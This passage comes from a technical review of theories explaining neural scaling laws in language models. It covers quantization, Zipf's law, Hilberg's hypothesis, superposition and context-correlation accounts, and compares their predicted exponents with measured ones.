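Michaud and colleagues first built a task that satisfies their premises. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of the remaining 100 is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with exponent s = 1.4. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

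The loss on any one subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly, generally sooner for common subtasks than for rare ones. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. This shows that many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve, at least on data designed for the purpose.

Even here the measured exponents differed from the theory's. For the number of training steps, the theory gives 0.29, but the networks achieved about 0.45. One reason is that the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. The theory has learning time proportional to 1/p_r, but the measured time was proportional to 1/p_r^0.81. In the theory's formula, this change raises the exponent only to about 0.35, so something else must account for the rest of the gap.

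For real language, the researchers used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Six of the models gave a parameter exponent α of 0.083. The researchers left out a seventh, the largest, because it was off the trend. If α = s − 1, then s is 1.083, and a log-log chart of the quanta's frequencies against their ranks should have a slope of about −1.08.

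Nobody has a list of a language model's quanta, so "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looks for candidates by clustering tokens. It takes 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly and computes the gradient for each one, which gives the direction in which training on that token would shift the model's parameters. Two tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same internal mechanisms. Grouping tokens by this similarity produced many clusters that make sense to a human reader, including one for continuing number sequences.

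Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the cluster sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24. The team described the measurement as quite imprecise and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so any prediction between about −1.0 and −1.4 would have been consistent with it. On the toy task, where the true slope is −1.4, the method gave about −1.1, which is another reason to consider this a weak test.

The predicted slope of −1.08 relies on an exponent of 0.083, which came from a fit without a floor, although the quantization model's own formula includes one. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same six models with a floor, which nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. The new exponent of about 0.16 changes the predicted slope to about −1.16. That is closer to −1.24, but the shift is well within the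 uncertainty, so it hardly strengthens the case.

The refit makes more difference to how loss scales with the number of parameters. With an exponent of 0.083 and no floor, halving the loss takes about 4,000 times as many parameters. With the refitted exponent of 0.16, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 80 times as many.

The assumption of discreteness looks weaker, and Michaud and colleagues call it probably their riskiest. If each token depended on one quantum, its loss would drop once, at a particular model size. Some tokens behave this way in the Pythia models, but most improve at several sizes. The theory can explain these tokens if many quanta contribute to each one, although a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. The sudden drops could also be noise, because the comparison didn't repeat the training runs with different random starting points. The team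 also doubts that quanta are independent, since some skills presumably build on others.

### Words are not skills

The third premise is that quanta follow a Zipf's law. Word counts don't establish this, although the law is well documented for words.

Kaplan's models used a vocabulary of 50,257 byte-pair tokens. Nearly all of them appear many times in billions of tokens of text, so the missing mass of the vocabulary is close to zero and can't explain why the loss keeps falling. The remaining gains must come from learning how tokens combine, which includes grammar, facts and skills. The frequencies of these combinations might follow a power law with a different exponent, or no power law at all.

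The Zipf exponents of words don't apply to quanta either. The data exponent would be near zero with the s of about 1 found for common words, and near 0.5 with the s of around 2 found in the steeper tail of large corpora. The corrected value of 0.37 corresponds to an s of about 1.58. The gradient clusters are far too imprecise to show whether quanta have such an exponent.

Dębowski tries to connect words and knowledge through entropy, the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to record a text. The link is a conjecture known as Hilberg's hypothesis. It holds that the entropy of the first t tokens is about

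h × t + C × t^θ

where C is a constant and θ lies between 0 and 1. The first term is a fixed cost per token, which no amount of reading reduces. The second is the cost of information that is new once and that an ideal reader can reuse afterwards. Its growth slows as the text gets longer. After N tokens, the next one costs h plus an amount proportional to N^−(1−θ), which is a scaling law for data with h as its floor.

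Dębowski's Santa Fe process is a toy text in which all this happens. Number the possible facts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fix the truth of each by flipping a coin, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each token names a fact, chosen at random under a Zipf distribution, and gives its value. Suppose the coin made fact 1 false and facts 3 and 7 true. A text might then run

(3, 1), (1, 0), (3, 1), (7, 1), (1, 0).

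The reader can't predict the values in the first, second and fourth tokens but already knows those in the third and fifth, which repeat earlier facts. The number of unpredictable bits therefore equals the number of different facts mentioned so far, here three. By Heaps' law this number grows as t^(1/s), so θ is 1/s and the data exponent is again 1 − 1/s. Hutter's learner learns from the same process, with the bits as labels.

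Real text is less tidy, and each step of the chain from Zipf's law to scaling needs its own assumptions:

- Getting from Zipf's law to Heaps' law is simple if the items come independently. For texts in which words cluster, Dębowski has to limit how much one mention of an item raises the chance of another. Strong clustering weakens the result.
- The step from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis requires that the text split into a sequence of references and a store of facts, independent of each other. Every fact must also add some minimum of information that the earlier facts don't supply. Many real facts are partly deducible, so this is a strong idealisation.
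- For the last step, the information in a trained model must be at most proportional to its number of parameters. The theorem then limits how fast the loss can fall. The data exponent can be at most 1 − θ and the parameter exponent at most (1 − θ)/θ, but no actual model has to reach these limits.

The chain starts from a Zipf's law for the items in the process. These items could be interpreted as facts, as in the example, or as words, because the form of a word is largely arbitrary and a reader has to learn each one separately. Dębowski conjectures that both interpretations could hold if the vocabulary and the rest of the knowledge in a text contain similar amounts of information.

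The theory's predicted exponents don't yet match Kaplan's measurements well. Experiments with a compression program on corpora of up to billions of tokens put θ at about 0.8. If models reach the theoretical limits, this gives a data exponent of 0.20 and a parameter exponent of 0.25, while Kaplan measured 0.095 and 0.076. Dębowski points to a difference in corpus size and says Kaplan used trillions of tokens, but Kaplan's largest training set had 23 billion. The lack of a loss floor in Kaplan's fits is a better explanation, since the theory's exponents describe only the loss above the floor. It doesn't obviously explain why Kaplan's data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, when the theory predicts the opposite.

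The corrected Hoffmann fit, which includes a floor, gives exponents of 0.37 and 0.35. Both are above the supposed limits, which is a more serious conflict than falling short of them. A data exponent of 0.37 would require θ to be at most 0.63, below the estimate of 0.8. That estimate may well be too high, because a compression program learns more slowly than an ideal reader and so makes the reusable part of the text look larger.

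### When word frequencies set the pace

Word frequencies can also slow learning directly, even when the training data are complete. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study a model that predicts the next word from the current one using a V × V table of weights. They train it by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the average loss. A rare word has little effect on that average, so its weights change slowly. With a suitable step size, the word at rank r takes on the order of r^s steps to learn.

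When s = 1, the model has learned roughly the top t words after t steps. These make up a share of about ln t/ln V of the text. If ε is the fraction of the removable error that is left, then ε = 1 − ln t/ln V, and so

t = V^(1−ε).

Ignoring constant factors, halving the error for a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 180 steps, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 11,000. The smaller the target error, the closer the number of steps comes to growing in proportion to the vocabulary. When s is above 1, vocabulary size stops mattering once the vocabulary is large, and the error falls as t^−(1−1/s), where t is the number of training steps. Hutter's result has the same exponent, but for the number of examples.

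Kunstner and Bach compare this with sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, which is a standard method for training language models. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, however small its effect on the average. At s = 1 the number of steps it needs grows only with the square root of V, which is about a hundred times fewer steps than gradient descent needs at common vocabulary sizes. Tests on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, came close to both predictions. The advantage depends on the heavy tail, and for s above 1 sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

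Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, keep the bigram task but limit the model's capacity instead of its training time. The model predicts the next word from a fixed list of d random numbers assigned to the current word. They measure how much worse the best model of this kind does than an unrestricted bigram model.

If s is above 1, this extra error falls as d^−(s−1). With a fixed vocabulary, the number of adjustable weights is proportional to d, so the exponent matches the quantization model's parameter exponent without assuming discrete skills. If s = 1 and d is much smaller than V, the extra error is proportional to ln(V/d)/ln V, which falls more slowly than any power of d. If s is below 1, lists much shorter than the vocabulary barely reduce the extra error.

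Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of 0.935 in WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and 0.944 in OpenWebText. Their formulas closely fitted the experiments on both collections. They consider the formulas for s of 1 or less a better match for Kaplan's scaling laws, but neither formula is a power law in d. At the exponents they measured, the frequencies of single words therefore explain the bigram results well but don't produce the power law in model size that larger language models show.

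## Whether scaling laws need long-tailed data

The theories so far assume a long tail and derive a power law from it. They leave open whether a long tail always produces power-law scaling, whether models can show power-law scaling without one, and whether the tail's exponent determines the scaling exponents of real language models. The second question is the easiest to test, because researchers can make artificial data without a long tail.

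### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues built a graph of 8,192 points and linked about 53,000 pairs of them at random, giving each point an average of about 13 neighbours. They generated texts from random walks on the graph, where each step goes to one of the current point's neighbours with equal probability and each point visited is a token. No point is much more common than the rest, and neither the tokens nor the token pairs have power-law frequencies. The team trained small transformers to predict the next point.

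The loss above the floor still fell roughly as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fit better than the best exponentials, with a mean squared error about 7 times smaller for parameters and about 24 times smaller for data.

Predicting the walk means estimating a table of step probabilities, and plain counting also does this at a power-law rate, so a power law in the amount of data is not surprising in itself. If a point has k neighbours and the walk has left it v times, counting gives an excess loss of about (k − 1)/(2v) at that point. Averaged over the whole graph, the excess loss is about 49,000/N, a power law with exponent 1. The transformers' slower rate, with exponent 0.75, still needs explaining, as does the power law in model size, which has no equivalent in counting.

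The same team then moved toward real language in steps. They collected word-pair statistics from a large set of educational web pages and generated text from these alone. They also generated text from one-layer and two-layer transformers, which capture more of the language than word pairs do. They trained two-layer models in the same way for each of the text rows below.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
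|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random walks on a graph with hubs | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Text from word-pair statistics | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The parameter exponent halves when the data changes from word pairs to real text, so the content of the data clearly matters. The training method also matters. Two-layer models trained on real text with longer contexts, larger batches and a different rule for scaling weights and learning rates had exponents of 0.35 and 0.51.

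Someone who thinks scaling laws need long-tailed data can reply that models trained on the walks do scale, but not as language models do. The parameter exponent for the walks is about twice that for real text, and the exponents change with the size of the graph. A graph of about 1,000 points gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68, and one of 50,000 points gave 2.44 and 1.36. Exponents that vary this much look more like local slopes of a curve than like a fixed power law. Barkeshli's team also warn that their fits depend on the range of sizes included, and that better tuning of each model might remove the power law in model size.

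The graph with hubs is an imperfect test of whether scaling laws need long-tailed data. Its token frequencies follow a power law, and its data exponent is nearly the same as that of the graph without a power law. But its Zipf exponent s is about 0.5, and the long-tail theories require s above 1. The word-pair text is also an imperfect test, because the team dropped every pair that occurred five times or fewer, about three-quarters of all distinct pairs.

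The walks therefore show that a loss curve can look like a power law over the usual range of measurement even when the data has no long tail, but not that such data can produce the exponents of real text.

### Crowding inside the network

A power law can also arise from the network's limited number of dimensions. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. These few thousand numbers have to distinguish more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts. Only d directions in a d-dimensional space can all be at right angles to each other, so any further features must share dimensions and interfere, which researchers call superposition.

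Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this question in a toy network that compresses 10,240 possible features into d numbers and is trained to restore them. They controlled how many features the network represented by adjusting how strongly training shrank the weights.

If the network represents each of the d most common features with its own direction and ignores the rest, the loss falls as d^−(s−1) when feature frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent s above 1, as in the quantization model. The loss doesn't follow a power law if the feature frequencies don't.

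If the network represents every feature, the loss comes from overlaps between features instead. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, and the loss is proportional to this average. The loss in the toy networks came close to this rate whether feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. The exponent depended on s again only when the power law was steep.

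Liu and colleagues found that four families of open language models also represent far more tokens than they have dimensions, and that their loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. A transformer of width d has roughly 12 × d² parameters per layer. If the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, the parameter count M grows as d³, and a loss proportional to 1/d falls as M^(−1/3). Liu and Gore (2026) make this argument in *Neural Scaling Universality*, with a similar 1/depth term for the number of layers. The exponent of 1/3 is close to the parameter exponents of 0.34 and 0.35 in the two Hoffmann fits.

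This is a better match than the random walks offer, and it doesn't require a long tail. But the evidence from real models is indirect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the comparison treats tokens as the features and is made at the output layer, so it doesn't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The review suggests testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

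### When a tail is enough

Board games allow a test of the long-tail theories outside language. AlphaZero is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted the positions in its games and found that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, with s between about 0.8 and 1.0 in Connect Four and Pentago. Random moves give a similar curve because all games share the same opening position and the possibilities multiply with each move, much as long strings outnumber short ones in Miller's random typing.

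In Connect Four, the networks' errors rose smoothly from common positions to rare ones, and larger networks had smaller errors. This supports the premise that models learn common things first. The evidence is stronger because the rare positions are easier. They tend to come late in the game, and a conventional search program solves them much faster. The quantization model predicts a sudden step in the errors rather than a smooth rise, though a board position is probably not a single quantum.

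Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the program chose its moves. Less randomness made the tail of the position frequencies steeper, and the exponent α relating playing strength to network size changed with it. The quality of the move choices held steady over this range, so the change in frequencies probably caused the change in scaling. But α and the tail exponent s did not follow the linear relation α = s − 1, which gives no improvement with size when s is 1 or below.

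Data that roughly follows Zipf's law does not guarantee that larger models perform better. Positions in Oware and Checkers also roughly follow the law, but beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. Players remove pieces in both games, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, making those positions unusually common. In Oware, the largest networks predicted these trivial endings better but lost accuracy on openings, which matter far more. Removing the late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, so their frequency does not fully explain why the larger networks played worse.

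The branching of a game tree explains the long tail in board games, but the quantization model assumes a long tail for skills without explaining it. Brill (2024) proposes a possible origin in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. Brill treats all possible inputs as sites on a high-dimensional grid and links two neighbouring sites if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Each cluster of linked sites is a subtask. If the links are random, percolation theory gives the sizes of the clusters. Large clusters are extremely rare when there are few links, and one giant cluster dominates when there are many. At the threshold between these two cases, the sizes follow a power law. In six or more dimensions, the cluster at rank r has a size proportional to 1/r², so s = 2.

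If each cluster is easy enough to learn on its own, this gives a parameter exponent of 1 and a data exponent of 1/2. The measured data exponents are 0.28 and 0.37. Brill takes the gap as a sign that language models could learn more efficiently from data, but it could equally mean that text doesn't have this structure. The predicted parameter exponent is even less certain, because it drops to about 0.39 if a model's capacity grows with its width instead of its parameter count. The theory also has no mechanism that would bring data near the threshold. Brill suggests that people choose datasets near it because data far below it are close to random and data far above it are too complex to learn. The experiments used simulated clusters and a nearest-neighbour method, not text or neural networks.

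In language, words form phrases and phrases form sentences, and a list of separate subtasks leaves out this structure. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) combines such a hierarchy with a long tail. In its artificial grammar, a label expands into a pair of symbols, each symbol into another pair, and so on down to the tokens. Every symbol has several possible expansions, and at one level of the tree their frequencies follow Zipf's law.

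The effect of the tail depends on the task. When a network predicts the label from the tokens and all expansions are equally common, the error stays high until the training set reaches a certain size, then drops. If the expansions follow a Zipf distribution, the error instead falls as a power law, and the tail sets its exponent to 1 − 1/s, as in Hutter's model. The power law begins after an initial phase whose length depends on the hierarchy.

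When a network has to predict the last token from the others, the loss follows a power law even when all expansions are equally common. With enough additional data, the network learns another level of the tree and can use a longer context. In a grammar with 32 symbols per level and 8 expansions per symbol, each new level takes about 64 times as much data and cuts the excess loss to about a quarter. The exponent is therefore ln 4/ln 64, or 1/3. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart trained transformers on versions of this grammar with tails of different steepness. The loss curves differed in their details and final loss, but all approached the same exponent.

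Real grammar is much less regular, and only one level had a long-tailed distribution. Still, language models predict the next token, so this result weakens the case that the Zipf exponent determines their data exponent.

### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a growing context to real text. Its theory requires measuring how correlations between tokens weaken with distance and how much a longer context helps.

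For each pair of token types, they compare how often the two occur k positions apart with how often they would do so by chance. They reduce the whole table of differences to one number for its overall strength (the largest singular value), which falls with distance roughly as k^−κ. A training set of N tokens gives estimates with random errors of about 1/√N, and a model can't learn from a correlation that is hidden by this noise. Correlations at distance k become detectable once k^−κ exceeds N^(−1/2), up to constant factors, so the usable context k* grows as

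k* ∝ N^(1/(2κ)).

The entropy of the next token, given the k tokens before it, falls toward its floor as k^−η, which is a form of Hilberg's hypothesis. Suppose the model quickly learns to use everything within its usable context. Its excess loss is then the uncertainty that only a longer context could remove, which is proportional to (k*)^−η. Putting in k* gives a data exponent of

β = η/(2κ).

The team tested this on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and on Wikipedia articles from WikiText.

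| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent η | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent κ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points of the loss curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, longest stretch fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and reduces the excess loss by about a fifth. The measured exponents agree well with the predictions, particularly for smaller training sets. According to the theory, the match should worsen with more data, as the usable context approaches the models' maximum context length.

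A stricter test is to compare the loss curves for each context length separately. These curves differ widely, but they nearly coincide after rescaling with the measured η and κ, as the theory predicts. The one exception was a Llama-style model on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with κ near 0.65. That value would imply a data exponent of 0.25, although the model's overall loss was still compatible with 0.185.

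The formula does not include the Zipf exponent. Word frequencies may well influence both η and κ, but the theory doesn't require a model of that influence. Setting s to about 1.23 in the quantization model would also give 0.185, but one could choose that value only by working backward from the result, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues measured both of their exponents independently of the loss curve they predict.

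The team counted correlations directly in the text but had to estimate η from the losses of well-trained language models at short context lengths, because there are far too many possible contexts to count entropies. Several kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that η is a property of the text.

The tests also cover a small range of scales. The usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, and the largest transformer had about 0.9 billion parameters. For WikiText, κ comes from distances of up to 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations fall at a different rate. η comes from three context lengths. Current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody knows whether the same exponents hold there.

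The predicted values are well below the 0.37 of the corrected Hoffmann fit. This is probably partly because Cagnetta's team fitted straight lines on log-log axes to the total loss, without subtracting a floor, which lowers both the predicted and the measured exponents. The two may still match once this is corrected, but the values can't be compared directly with exponents from fits that include a floor.

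Liu and Gore take the opposite view, that the data exponent is always about 1/3 and the text affects only the constant factors. Their argument concerns softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few options, the gradients shrink as a power law as the network approaches them, and the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time, even if the data contain no power law. When training uses each token once, more data means more steps, so the same exponent applies to data. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports language-model losses that decay with exponents close to 1/3. Scores inside some of the models' attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, also grow at about the rate the theory predicts, but scores in the output layer do not.

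Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28 and the corrected value of 0.37 lie on either side of 1/3. But when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same data separately for each model size, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, which is wide for a constant that is supposed to be universal. The random walks' exponent of 0.75 is not a fair counterexample, because probabilities aren't concentrated when a walker has 13 equally likely next steps.

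The two theories may partly describe different limits. Cagnetta's team used large enough models and enough computing power that only data limited performance, whereas Liu and Gore think that the number of steps limits ordinary training. Training models on several corpora with different values of η and κ, using each token once and fitting every curve with a floor, would help decide between the theories. Cagnetta's theory predicts a different exponent for each corpus, while Liu and Gore's predicts 1/3 for all.
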